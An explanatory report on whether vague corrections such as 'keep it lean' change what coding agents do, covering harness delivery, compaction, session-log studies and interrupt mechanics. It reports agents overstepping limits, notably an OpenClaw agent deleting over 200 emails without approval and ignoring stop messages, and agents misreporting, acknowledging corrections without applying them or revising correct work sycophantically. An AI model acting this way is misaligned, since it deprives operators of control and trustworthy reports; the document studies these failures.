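# Do Vague Corrections Change What a Running AI Agent Does?

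## What a vague correction leaves open and what counts as a response

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by repeatedly choosing actions, such as editing files or clicking links, and reading the results. The person who supervises it, called the operator here and usually the "user" or "developer" in studies, can send it messages while it works. A correction is a message that tells the agent to do something differently. It may name the exact change, or it may be a vague remark, such as "too heavy, keep it lean", that leaves open what to change, how far, where, or for how long.

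Finding out whether a vague correction changes an agent's behavior takes some care, because the agent may never receive it, may interpret it differently than the operator intended, or may comply for a while and then return to its earlier behavior. Most research on the question dates from 2026 and concerns coding agents. Much of it tests explicit corrections, so its findings apply only partly to vague ones.

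### How an agent works

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the basic cycle in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Software sends the model a prompt containing the operator's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model answers with either a message to the operator or a tool call, which is a request to run a command or edit a file. The software carries out any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a message instead of another tool call. Everything from the operator's message to that final message is one turn.

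The harness is the software around the model. It runs the model's actions, passes on messages and controls what text goes into the prompt. An operator's correction therefore has no effect until the harness adds it to the prompt, and harnesses differ in when they do that. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, the guide to another widely used coding agent, a correction typed without stopping the agent waits until the current tool calls finish.

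The context window limits how much the model can take into account at once. It has to hold the conversation, the files the agent has opened and the output of its commands. As a long session approaches the limit, the harness replaces earlier parts of the session with a summary, a process called compaction. Anthropic warns that compaction may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation, and a summary can easily omit a five-word remark.

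A new session starts with an empty context window. The main thing that carries over is the memory file, a stored text with a name like CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md that the harness gives the agent at the start. Operators write these files themselves, and Claude Code can also save notes from the corrections it receives. Anthropic describes both as "context, not enforced configuration", meaning that the model reads them but does not have to follow them.

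Many studies also replace the human with a user simulator, a language model that plays the operator, so that researchers can test many agents under similar conditions. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026) bases its simulated users on recorded coding sessions. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) instructs its simulator to accept the agent's work about 55% of the time, send a short correction about 30% of the time, and paste in an error or a failing test about 7% of the time. One of its sample corrections, "put it in utils", is short but specifies where the code should go, so a simulator's short corrections are not necessarily vague.

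### One remark, many readings

Suppose an operator asks an agent to add an export feature to a web app so that customers can download their data. After 40 actions, the agent has installed three packages (libraries of ready-made code) and built a configuration system with settings such as file formats and column names. The operator checks the work so far and writes "too heavy, keep it lean".

The remark could be about the packages, the amount of code or the configuration system. Each reading leads to different work. An agent that removes packages, for example, may have to write more code of its own, which is the opposite of what an operator worried about code size wants. How much to cut is also unclear. Deleting one unused package would make the code leaner, and so would replacing everything with a single twenty-line function. The operator may be talking about this feature or about the whole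 project, where other parts could be just as heavy. The remark could also be a verdict on the current code, a rule for the rest of the task, or a lasting preference that should shape next month's work.

A more specific correction would be "remove the configuration system and add no more packages in this project". This settles the target, the degree, the scope and most of the duration, and it implies that the three packages already installed can stay. But to write it, the operator has to have read enough of the work to know that a configuration system exists and is the problem. The vague remark has one advantage: it covers cases the operator has not thought of. An agent that followed the specific version to the letter could still build an elaborate plug-in mechanism, as long as it installed no more packages.

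A vague correction also makes the result harder to judge. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real coding sessions, classifies an over-engineered solution as misread intent, where the request left room for interpretation and the agent interpreted it wrongly. It has a separate category for breaking an instruction that the developer stated literally. Anyone who reads the log can see that a fourth package violates the specific correction, but after "keep it lean", the same package might be a violation, a misreading, or a sound judgement that the feature needs it.

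Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 users of conversational assistants for *Feedback by Design* and found that they often fell back on vague instructions like "Improve the flow" or "Fix the vocabulary". Some put this down to laziness. Others could tell that something was wrong but struggled to say what; one lacked "the right adjectives". The interviews dealt mostly with chat rather than long agent runs, but an operator who glances at unfamiliar code from 40 actions is hardly better placed to be precise.

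Context fills some of the gaps. The user study in *SWE-WhatIf* uses a language model to decide whether a person's message pushes back on the agent, with instructions to consider what the person wrote and what the agent had just done, rather than tone alone. "Keep it lean" also has to be read in context. It is a general design preference if sent before the agent has started, but at action 40 it is a complaint about something the agent has built. If the agent has just finished the configuration system, the complaint is most likely about that, though this is still a guess.

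### Where a correction can fail

Between the operator's keyboard and a lasting change in behavior there are five stages, and a correction can fail at any of them.

| Stage | What has to happen | Failure in the export example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | The harness puts the remark into the text that the model reads | The remark sits in a queue while the agent finishes the configuration system |
| Interpretation | The agent arrives at a reading close to what the operator meant | The operator meant the configuration system; the agent shortens the comments in the code |
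| Action | The agent's next actions fit that reading | The agent replies that it will drop the configuration system, then adds two more settings to it |
| Persistence | The changed behavior lasts through the rest of the same task | The agent deletes the system and, 30 actions later, builds a new one to handle date formats |
| Transfer | The changed behavior appears in later tasks where the correction applies | A week later the operator asks for an import feature and the agent installs four packages |

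An operator who finds a fourth package in the project cannot tell from the package alone whether the remark arrived late, the agent interpreted "heavy" differently, or compaction erased the remark partway through the task. These failures need different remedies, since rewording the remark will not deliver a message stuck in a queue and saving it to a memory file will not correct a misunderstanding. A remark that reaches the main agent also may not reach the one doing the editing, because Claude Code can hand work to subagents, helper agents that usually start with their own fresh context window.

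The last two stages are also hard to score when the correction is vague. If the operator wanted only this one feature trimmed, heavy code in next week's import feature is not a failure, and an agent that cuts that code to a minimum has over-corrected. Over-correction is a change that goes beyond what the operator wanted or damages work that was right. It can also happen within the task, for instance if the agent removes the package that handled accented characters and the exported files come out garbled.

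### Uptake is a comparison

Uptake is the difference between what an agent does after a correction and what it would have done without it. The comparison is needed because agents often change course for other reasons. If the agent installs no more packages after the remark, but the feature needed only the three it already had, the remark had no effect. If it installs a fourth when it would otherwise have installed six, the remark had an effect, even though the operator sees only that the project got heavier.

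Testing whether a vague correction changes what an agent does takes more than one run. A tester can copy the project and the conversation as they stood at action 40, let the agent continue several times with the remark and several times without it, and compare the two groups using one of several formulas. The group without the remark should get a placebo message with no corrective content, such as "please continue", because any message may prompt the agent to stop and review its work.

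*XYEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of comparison to measure how far agents follow bad advice. It ran existing test tasks with and without a plausible but wrong suggestion from the user, leaving the rest of each task unchanged. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 67.4% without the suggestion and 36.0% with it. The method applies to vague corrections better than the numbers do, because the suggestions were specific and, in these tasks, came with the initial request, before the agent had built anything.

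*Your Wish Is My Commit* (Jiang, Sabouri and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading the raw record can be without a comparison group. A simulated developer asked two coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, ten times in a row for further refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does) of small programs that were already clean. It never named a file, a target or a reason. The agents left the code alone in only 454 of 3,000 turns. They also added far more than they removed. On the algorithm programs, Claude Opus 4.8 added about 42 named code elements per program and deleted about 7. The request was to refactor, not to shrink the code, so this doesn't prove that agents ignore a call for lean code. But an edit after a vague remark is weak evidence of anything, since agents edit after almost any prompt, and the edit may well make the code bigger.

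### Apologies, promises and finished tasks

An agent will usually respond agreeably to "too heavy, keep it lean". It may apologize, promise a simpler design, or report at the end that it has slimmed the feature down. These are acknowledgements, statements that the agent has understood or will comply, and they don't count as uptake. One reason is that, as Bolin explains, every turn in Codex ends with a message to the user, which marks the point where the model has stopped calling tools. A closing "done" therefore appears whether or not the work changed as the operator wanted.

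What agents say does not always match what they do. A participant told Sharma and colleagues that an assistant "apologized but repeats the same answer". *TellOnce* (2026), a system for turning corrections into later checks, describes coding agents that acknowledge a correction, or even repeat the rule in their plan, but then fail to apply it in the result. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, agents sometimes stated that no further change was needed but edited the code in the same turn. Claude Opus 4.8 did this on student programs in 71.7% of the turns that contained such a statement, although the study identified the statements by keyword search and may have misclassified some.

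Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, gave two Gemini 2.5 models ambiguous requests, resolved the ambiguity in a later message, and scored separately whether the model acknowledged the correction and whether it revised its work. In coding tasks the models acknowledged 93.5% of corrections and revised their work after 86.4%. In writing tasks they acknowledged 84.0% and revised after 94.3%, so you can't reliably tell whether a model revised its work from whether it acknowledged the correction. These gaps are modest, but the dialogues were short and the corrections explicit, which are about the easiest conditions for a correction.

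The same study found that old assumptions can survive a revision, especially in code, where they become part of interfaces and dependencies. In the export example, the agent might delete the configuration system but leave a function that still requires a bundle of settings on every call. An operator who checks only whether the configuration files are gone would count that as full compliance.

A finished task is no better as evidence, because the export feature can work and pass every test with the configuration system in place, and the agent would probably have finished it without the remark. The operator needs to look at the aspects of the work that the remark was about. *AgentHabit* (2026), a scheme for classifying agent behavior, applies the same principle to the checks that agents make after criticism. It gives one label to a recheck that appears in the record and another to a recheck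 that the agent only claims to have made.

### When the agent has reason to object

Instant compliance is still not the ideal response to a vague correction. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) describes a user who responds to tested code with "No, that's wrong. Redo it." The user may have found a real bug, changed the requirements or misread a correct result, and each calls for a different response. Bui distinguishes a false reversal, where the agent breaks correct work because of mistaken criticism, from a missed correction, where the agent leaves a fault in place despite valid criticism. When five Gemini models reviewed code patches under mistaken criticism, the rate of false reversals ranged from about 9% to 28%. It fell almost to zero when the agent wrote down its claims and the evidence for them before reading the criticism.

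Bui's rule for a vague complaint is that the agent should keep work that has passed its checks and ask which case failed, or ask one question before editing if it was already unsure of several things. The rule suits complaints about errors better than complaints about taste, because passing tests show that the export works but not whether it is too heavy. Still, the agent in the example could have good reason to hesitate, since the original request may have asked for adjustable file formats and the configuration system may be the simplest way to provide them. In that case, asking "Do you mean the packages or the settings?" would be better than a quick deletion. The question would still count as a response, because without the remark the agent would have carried on building.

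In *SWE-chat*, a collection of real coding sessions, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns. That figure covers all turns, not only those that follow a vague remark, but it suggests that an operator who writes "keep it lean" will usually get the agent's guess at what that means.

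## What logs of real sessions show about corrections

Some developers publish complete records of their sessions with coding agents, including the prompts, replies and tool calls. These logs show how often people correct agents and what they complain about, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the corrections work.

### How often developers push back

Baumann and colleagues collect the SWE-chat dataset from developers who log their sessions with a tool called Entire and store the records in public code repositories. The September 2026 version contains almost 18,000 sessions and over 229,000 prompts from more than 700 repositories. About 69% of the sessions used Claude Code, and the figures for interruptions and pushback come only from those sessions.

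Developers interrupted the agent on 4.5% of turns and pushed back against its finished work on 45.7%, together about half. The agent stopped to ask for clarification on only about 3%. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* cites an older pushback figure of 41%, from an earlier release of the data with less than a third as many sessions.

Because pushback is about ten times as common as interruption, most of the corrections in SWE-chat reached an agent that had already stopped. The median turn lasted only about 20 seconds. The logs contain fewer examples of an operator writing "keep it lean" at action 40 of a long run. Interruptions often come just before the agent starts building. In 14.7% of interrupted turns, the last tool call was the one that ends Claude Code's planning mode, although that call makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls.

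Baumann and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pushback. In a correction, the developer supplies missing information, points out a mistake or changes direction ("you changed the wrong file"). In a rejection, the developer refuses the work without explaining what was wrong ("undo that"). In a failure report, the developer says that something is broken ("it's still crashing"). A developer who changes the plan halfway through also counts as correcting the agent, so pushback doesn't always mean the agent made an error.

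"Too heavy, keep it lean" fits none of the three categories neatly. It gives a direction, like a correction, but is hardly more specific than a rejection. It might not count as pushback at all, because the language model that sorted the prompts was told to treat "change the button color to blue" as routine iteration. On 100 prompts that people had labeled, that model separated pushback from other prompts correctly 79% of the time and picked the right category 67% of the time. So "about half" is a rough figure, and nobody has counted the vague corrections within it.

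Another model sorted whole SWE-chat sessions by the developer's behavior. The most common type was the "expert nitpicker", who keeps a stable goal and makes precise technical corrections. "Vague requesters" give broad instructions and leave the decisions to the agent, and "mind changers" switch goals partway through. The prevalence of expert nitpickers suggests that the typical correction in SWE-chat is more specific than "keep it lean", although a precise developer can still sometimes be vague. The developers are early adopters who agreed to publish their sessions, and about 16% of the sessions come from the logging company's own repository.

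### What the complaints are about

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* looks more closely at what developers objected to. Of its 20,574 sessions, 5,785 come from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies overlap. The rest come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories, mostly from code editors.

GPT-5.4, a language model, read each whole session and recorded episodes in which the developer visibly objected to something the agent had done, producing 29,896 candidates. In a second pass, it discarded those that the quoted evidence did not support, leaving 16,118. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% genuine. They also rated how completely the model had covered 30 sessions, and the ratings averaged 1.77 out of 2. The episodes' labels are less certain, since the model matched the experts on the kind of problem 84% of the time and on its cause 72% of the time.

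The most common complaint, in 38.33% of episodes, was that the agent had violated a constraint the developer had stated explicitly. Some of these cases involved instructions similar to "keep it lean". Agents added checks on already validated data to scripts that developers had told them to keep minimal, and expanded a small database change into a full migration workflow.

The agent misread what the developer wanted in 26.95% of episodes, and 44.10% of those misreadings involved an underspecified request. An episode can have more than one label. One developer asked "could we paginate?" and the agent built infinite scroll, where more items load as the user scrolls. The developer then asked how to get to the next page.

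The study's method favors finding more disobedience than vagueness, so these shares don't establish that vagueness is the smaller problem. A developer can easily complain about a broken rule, but one who gave a loose instruction may just accept the result or fix it. The second pass also discarded roughly 2,700 candidate misreadings because the developer had not objected. The underspecification label applies to the original request, and the study does not record whether the developer's correction was itself vague.

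Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of episodes per developer message fell. Violated constraints and agents' inaccurate reports about their own work made up a growing share of these episodes, while faulty code and wrong diagnoses made up a shrinking share. The growing share shows that other problems declined faster, not that agents violated more constraints than before.

Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, found a different trend on Reddit. They searched 163,487 posts for cases where an agent carried out a task in a way the user did not expect, and sorted 6,623 such failures into 23 categories. Ignored instructions made up 13.0% of these failures, and departures from the expected course, such as an agreed plan, made up 11.5%. The larger group containing both categories fell from 31.43% of reports in January 2025 to 20.65% in June 2026, while complaints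 about agents that kept running without making progress or used too many resources grew.

Neither trend shows whether agents have become better at taking corrections, because both are shares of complaints, and complaints depend on what people notice and bother to write down. Mittal and colleagues checked this by showing 73 experienced users short scenarios of different failures. The number of participants who had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it came up on Reddit. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery or apology in response to feedback had experienced it, but no participant had mentioned it when asked to recall a failure, and it made up only 1.3% of the Reddit reports.

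### Why 91% is not a success rate

In the 20,574 sessions, 91.49% of visible resolutions came after the developer pushed back. The percentage is out of resolutions, not corrections, so it would be wrong to quote it as evidence that corrections work nine times out of ten. Converting the published percentages into counts makes the difference clear.

| What the log shows | Episodes | Share of all 16,118 |
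|---|---|---|
| No clear sign of a fix | 14,614 | 90.67% |
| The agent fixed the problem after pushback | 1,376 | 8.54% |
| The developer took over | 83 | 0.51% |
| The agent fixed the problem without pushback | 45 | 0.28% |

The 91.49% is 1,376 divided by the 1,504 episodes with a visible resolution (9.33% of the total). It shows how visible fixes came about. A success rate would be the share of all corrections that led to a fix. The difference matters because the study only counts an episode if the developer objected at some point. If a clinic admits only patients who take a certain drug, nearly everyone who recovers there will have taken it, even if the drug is useless.

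Dividing by all episodes gives 8.5%, but that isn't a success rate either, because it counts unknown outcomes as failures. The model was told to label an outcome "unknown" unless the conversation contained a clear sign of a fix, and developers seldom say that a fix worked. They usually just make their next request. The true rate could be anywhere from 8.5% to about 99%, which is what it would be if every unknown episode had ended with a successful correction.

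The figure for self-correction, 2.99% of visible resolutions, has a similar problem. It leaves out mistakes that the agent notices and repairs before the developer complains, because these don't count as episodes.

### Trouble in the next session

The same study compared consecutive sessions in the same repository. The chance of an episode was 0.519 if the previous session had at least one and 0.336 if it had none. One possible explanation is that the agent starts the new session without the earlier corrections and repeats its mistakes.

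But some projects are harder than others, and that alone could produce the gap. Suppose half of all projects are difficult, with trouble in 62% of their sessions, and half are easy, with trouble in 20%. Suppose also that nothing carries over from one session to the next. A troubled session is then more likely to belong to a difficult project, which makes trouble in the following session more likely too:

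- after a troubled session: (0.62 × 0.62 + 0.20 × 0.20) / (0.62 + 0.20) = 0.518
- after a trouble-free session: (0.38 × 0.62 + 0.80 × 0.20) / (0.38 + 0.80) = 0.335

These invented projects involve no forgetting, yet they reproduce the real figures almost exactly. Differences between developers could have the same effect, since some complain more readily than others.

The same type of problem also tends to recur from one session to the next. When two consecutive sessions both had problems, malformed commands were about four times as likely as usual in the second if they had occurred in the first. For example, an agent might use syntax that the developer's version of PowerShell, a Windows command-line program, does not accept. Such errors could recur because the agent forgot a correction, or because the developer has an unusual setup that causes errors for any agent. To distinguish these explanations,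 a researcher would need to know whether the developer had to give the same correction twice and whether the harness had saved it the first time.

### Ways of repairing a conversation

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, compared how people try to get a conversation back on track. The Stanford team analyzed 249,834 ordinary chats on the Claude.ai website from April and May 2026, excluding agents such as Claude Code. The team used a language model to identify friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, and found it in 49.7% of conversations. The similarity to SWE-chat's 50% is a coincidence, because SWE-chat's figure is a share of prompts rather than conversations, and friction also includes problems like a link that the assistant could not open.

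Vague requests contributed to friction in about 61% of the affected conversations. An underspecified request was the source in 18.8%, and such a request combined with a misreading by the model in another 42.0%. The coding study attributed only 15.36% of its episodes to underspecified instructions. The setting may explain some of the difference, but the labeling rules also differed. The coding study counted only episodes in which the developer objected. Its labeling model was instructed to answer "cannot determine" rather than guess at a cause, and it gave that answer for 27% of episodes.

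Users actively tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. Some approaches ended well more often than others:

| What the user did | Productive outcomes |
|---|---|
| Challenged the model's reasoning | 81.5% |
| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Checked for a misunderstanding, for example by asking questions (all such responses) | 67.1% |
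| Corrected a misunderstanding directly (all such responses) | 61.8% |

Repeating or rewording the request led to unproductive outcomes more often than other approaches did. When users changed only the wording, 19.8% of the conversations ended unproductively.

Asking for a simpler output is the closest match to "keep it lean", but the 80.3% figure may overstate how well that correction would work on an agent. In a chat, the model can just write a shorter answer, while the agent in the export example has to find and undo work across several files. "Productive" is also a loose standard, because it means that a language model judged the friction to have led to clarification, refinement or learning, and the user may have done some of that work. People also choose a response that suits the problem. Someone who can challenge the model's reasoning already has an idea of where it went wrong, so that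 conversation may already have been easier to fix.

Shao and colleagues classify vague dissatisfaction as passive, meaning that the user leaves the recovery to the assistant. The same category includes terse commands, simplified prompts and "no preference" answers, so the data can't isolate the effect of a vague remark. The labels are also hard to verify, because Anthropic ran the analysis and gave the researchers only group totals. The researchers tested their labeling instructions on samples of ten conversations from another dataset, where the model's labels initially matched the human labels 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until the model labeled everything in the samples correctly, which shows little about how it performs on new conversations.

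The interviews by Sharma and colleagues help explain why people use weak repairs. Participants often started by rewording or repeating the request because it took little effort. Some then added detail or broke the task into smaller steps, while others started a new chat, tried another model or finished the work themselves. One participant stopped giving feedback if the assistant got basic things wrong more than twice, and another abandoned a task after 15 to 20 minutes without success. Most of the five inexperienced participants had not known that they could give feedback.

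In a follow-up study, Sharma and colleagues had 20 people complete tasks with ChatGPT and with a modified interface that helped them express feedback. Participants gave more and better feedback with the modified interface. Some operators who give vague corrections might therefore be more specific if the interface helped them.

### What the logs leave out

An operator who finds the export feature too heavy can delete the configuration system without telling the agent. SWE-chat gives some idea of how common this might be by comparing the code agents wrote with the code developers eventually saved to the project. In sessions where agents contributed code, developers dropped 29.8% of the agents' lines. Agents replaced another 8.1%, typically after pushback. Some of the dropped code was probably never meant to last, but developers evidently discard a lot of work that they don't ask the agent to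 redo.

The logs can also omit some of what the agent did. In the 20,574-session study, about 4,900 candidates were filtered out because they depended on the agent not having done something that it might have done outside the exported chat. In such sessions, a reader cannot tell whether the agent acted on a correction or only promised to.

Abandoned sessions are often missing because Entire publishes a session only when the developer commits the resulting work. Baumann and colleagues' success ratings average 73.2 out of 100, but they estimated that the average would drop to 58.6 if abandoned sessions made up 20% of the true total and each scored zero. The missing sessions could easily include the worst failures of correction, where the developer tried several times and gave up. Operators also can't object to problems they don't notice, and participants in Mittal and colleagues' survey considered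 the most severe failures the hardest to notice.

Even a complete log records only one version of each session, so it lacks the comparison run needed to measure uptake. Without that run, a correction can appear to have worked when it did not, because people are most likely to complain when the work looks particularly bad, and work at a low point often improves somewhat with or without a complaint. Other teams, however, have started to turn SWE-chat sessions into repeatable tasks with simulated users.

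## How a message reaches an agent that is already working

If the agent has stopped, as it had for most of the pushback in SWE-chat, the operator's message starts the next turn. A message sent while the agent is working can't affect a response the model has already started, because the model writes each response from a fixed prompt. The harness can either add the message to the next prompt or cancel what the agent is doing.

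Suppose the operator types "too heavy, keep it lean" at action 40, while the agent is running a four-minute test command. The harness queues the remark. When the tests finish, the harness appends their output to the conversation, then adds the remark and sends everything to the model. The model's next decision is the first that the remark can influence, so nothing the agent does before then counts as ignoring it.

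### Stopping, inserting and queueing

An operator can stop the current action, insert the message once that action finishes, or queue the message until the whole turn ends. Anthropic's *Interactive mode* and OpenAI's *Codex CLI features* list the keys for doing this in the two agents' terminal versions, and OpenAI's *Codex App Server* describes the command other programs can send to interrupt Codex.

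| | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | Esc cancels the running tool call | An interrupt cancels the turn |
| Insert | Enter passes the message on when the running tool calls finish | Enter adds the message to the current turn |
| Queue | Commands wait for the end of the turn, but ordinary messages don't | Tab holds the message for the next turn |

Stopping is the fastest option, but it loses the result of whatever was running. Anthropic notes that Claude keeps the work it did before the stop, so the configuration system in the export example would still be in the project.

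Claude Code and Codex handle waiting messages differently when the operator interrupts. In Claude Code, pressing Esc sends them right away. Cunningham (2026), in *tui*, describes a change to Codex that makes an interrupt return them to the input box. The operator then has to send them again, and someone who interrupts Codex and walks away could easily believe that it received the correction.

Inserting a message is slower than interrupting but lets the current action finish. Claude Code users can also press Ctrl+Enter, which moves a running shell command or subagent to the background and lets the model read the message immediately. If the action can't move to the background, Ctrl+Enter interrupts the turn.

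Queueing suits follow-up work, such as "now write the documentation". It is usually a poor choice for a correction, because the agent first finishes the work the operator objects to. *Steer, Don't Queue* announced that the coding agent Amp had switched its default from queueing messages to inserting them, so that it would act on feedback sooner. Amp suggests writing "When done, then ..." if a request can wait.

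A delay is more likely to cause a misunderstanding when a correction is vague, because the meaning of a vague correction can depend on what the agent has just done. "Remove the configuration system" still means the same thing three actions later. But if a user writes "Too heavy" about the configuration system and the agent has since written a long set of tests, the agent could trim the tests and leave the configuration system alone, even though the harness delivered the whole message.

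The documented behavior may also differ from what an operator sees. In *A practical Codex app Steer workflow*, a user reports sending "go" five times while the agent was working. Codex applied the messages only after finishing its current turn, which looked more like queueing than inserting. This is one person's test, and the task may not have given Codex a point at which to insert the messages. An agent that is writing a single long answer without calling tools makes no later model request in that turn that could include a new message.

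### What may already be under way

A model can make several tool calls in one response. If Claude Code has just made calls for three file edits, a correction inserted at that point may arrive too late to stop any of them.

OpenClaw's *Steering queue* describes a finer rule for this open-source agent, which people often control through chat apps. When the agent's tool calls run one after another, the harness checks for new messages after the first call has started. If it finds one, it skips the calls that have not begun and tells the model they did not run. When the calls run in parallel, the harness launches them together, so it cannot skip any. The same "keep it lean" message could therefore prevent two edits or none, depending on whether the edits run one after another or in parallel.

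The agent may also have written a plan earlier in the conversation. A new message does not delete that plan, so the model reads both and has to work out which steps the message cancels. This is easy if the message is "remove the configuration system" but not if it is "keep it lean", which could apply to any step or to none.

Subagents are easier to overlook because, in Claude Code, they work separately from the main agent and return a summary when they finish. Even a fork, a subagent that starts with a copy of the conversation, works this way. Suppose a subagent is building the configuration system when the operator presses Ctrl+Enter. The main agent reads the remark and may reply that it will simplify the design, while the subagent continues its original assignment in the background. Claude Code has a separate shortcut for killing background subagents.

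According to OpenAI's *Subagents*, a Codex operator can reach a subagent in two ways, by switching to its thread or by asking the main agent to redirect or stop it. The second way adds another interpretation, since the main agent has to decide what "too heavy" means before passing it on. If it tells the subagent to use fewer packages, nothing in that instruction shows that the operator meant the settings.

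Claude Code's /btw command is for side questions about the current work. It answers from the existing conversation without interrupting the agent, and neither the question nor the answer enters the conversation history. An operator who types a correction there may get an agreeable reply, but the working agent sees neither the correction nor the reply.

### Withdrawing the old plan but keeping the context

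To stop an agent, the harness cancels its request to the model, which usually runs on a separate server. By then, some of the old response may already be waiting in a queue on that server.

Zhang, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Serving a Revisable World*, measured how much old output still arrives after a request is cancelled. In 18 trials with vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, the total was 170 tokens (words or parts of words), or about nine per trial. The server can also waste time on the cancelled request, then spend more time reprocessing the conversation for its replacement.

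Their system, RETIRE, gives each attempt at a task a version number. In their example, an agent is changing an API, the interface through which other programs use the code, when the user asks it to keep the existing one and change only what lies behind it. The harness writes a revised prompt, and the server then does the following:

1. It makes the new version current and rejects any further output from the old one, including output already in a queue.
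2. It stops the old version's remaining computation at the next safe point.
3. It compares the two prompts and keeps the stored computation for the opening part that they share, such as the project files that the model has already processed.
4. It starts the new version from there.
5. It frees the old version's memory in the background.

In a test where 90% of the prompt stayed the same, this cut the median wait for the new version's first token from 1,127 to 951 milliseconds, a difference an operator would hardly notice. The effect was much larger when corrections came in quick succession. Zhang and colleagues replayed the timing of 24 real interruptions from the busiest two minutes of a month of coding-agent use. With ordinary cancellation, about 40,000 obsolete tokens got through and only three of nine final versions produced any output. With RETIRE, no obsolete tokens got through and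 all nine made progress.

The replay used artificial prompts, so it shows that the server can keep up with changes of plan, not that agents follow corrections better. The "useful context" that RETIRE keeps is stored computation, which saves time but does not change what the model reads. If the harness leaves the old plan in the revised prompt, the model will still read it. RETIRE also cannot uninstall a package or recover a deleted file, because it leaves outside actions to the harness.

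### How models rank the text they receive

A prompt mixes text from several sources, and developers train models to give some sources more authority than others. In 2024, OpenAI researchers called this ranking the instruction hierarchy. System instructions, which usually come from the company that built the product, rank above the user's messages. Text that tools return, such as web pages, files and command output, ranks lowest. The model should use tool text as information but not obey commands in it, mainly so that a malicious web page cannot take control of the agent.

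A correction typed into the agent's input box normally ranks as a user instruction. OpenClaw, for example, inserts it as a user message after the tool results. The agent should therefore give it more weight than a code comment that recommends a configuration system. But if the system instructions require every feature to have configurable settings, the agent should keep them. A vague correction makes this conflict hard to spot, because the agent can appear to satisfy both instructions by keeping the settings and shortening something else.

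The same words have less authority if the agent finds them in a file or on a web page. An operator who writes "too heavy" in a code comment or an issue tracker relies on the agent to treat text it reads through a tool as a request. Some agents will, especially if the operator has told them to act on review comments. Quoting the words in a chat app can also reduce their authority, since OpenClaw treats quoted material as conversation data rather than as a command.

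A correction in the system instructions would rank highest of the three, but operators often can't edit those instructions during a run. It would also need to make sense for the whole session. For example, "Keep it lean" as a standing system instruction could lead the agent to cut things that the operator never complained about. Memory files are a separate case, because harnesses differ in how they present them to the model.

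The hierarchy is a trained tendency, so a model may fail to follow it, whereas permission settings are enforced by software. In Claude Code's manual mode, for example, the agent has to ask before it edits a file or runs a shell command. An operator could use such settings to control package installation, but they can't enforce "lean".

### The OpenClaw email case

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. In a post quoted by Willison (2026), she wrote that she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete from the inbox, and had told it "don't action until I tell you to". The same arrangement had worked well on what she called her "toy inbox", for weeks according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026).

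On Yue's real inbox, the agent began deleting emails without approval. Willison describes a screenshot of the conversation in which one of the agent's commands included the note "Nuclear option", followed by a plan to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, but the agent kept issuing commands.

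Yue wrote that she could not stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini, the computer it was running on. TechBriefly reports a loss of more than 200 emails. Gizmodo reports that the agent later said it remembered the rule about approval and had "violated" it.

Yue says the deletions happened because her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. The smaller inbox caused no trouble, which fits her explanation, but it is still her inference, and controlled experiments on compaction are better evidence of how often such losses happen. The agent later said it remembered the instruction, but that doesn't show whether the instruction was in its context window during the deletions, because a model can pick up the rule from the question and agree that it broke it.

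Agents also overstep limits for other reasons. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes a benchmark, AuthorizationBench, in which agents went beyond what the user had authorized in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. The benchmark deliberately put agents in tempting situations, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Still, the result means a lost instruction is only one possible explanation for what happened to Yue.

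The loss of the original instruction would not explain why the stop messages failed, because those were new. According to its release notes, version 2026.2.24 of the software, numbered for the day after Willison's post, added "stop openclaw" and the exact message "do not do that" to the phrases that make the harness abort a run (OpenClaw, 2026). Both match what Yue had typed. This suggests that the earlier version handled them as ordinary messages, which may have waited behind the work they were meant to stop. But the screenshot doesn't show what the model received, so the model may instead have received the messages and continued working.

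OpenClaw now warns that queuing or inserting a request to stop in ordinary language does not confirm that the work has stopped. Its stop command takes a separate route and reports the outcome.

Yue's messages were very explicit, so we can learn little from the case about how agents interpret vague corrections. But a vague correction can get stuck in the same way, and the operator is less likely to notice. Someone whose "keep it lean" never arrived would see only that the export feature was still too heavy, and would probably blame the model.

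### How to check that a message arrived

An operator can rule out most delivery failures in a few minutes:

1. **Look at the message on the screen.** Claude Code shows it in gray until the model starts responding to it. In Codex, check whether an interrupt has put it back in the input box.
2. **Find it in the session log.** Claude Code keeps its logs under `~/.claude/projects/` and Codex under `~/.codex/sessions/`. The remark should appear as a user message, in full.
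3. **Find the next model response after it.** A saved message is not necessarily one that the model has read, as OpenClaw points out in its documentation. Judge only the actions that the model chose in that response or later, and ignore commands that were already running.
4. **Check which agent did the work.** If a subagent made the edits, look for the remark in the subagent's own thread or in the instructions that the main agent gave it.
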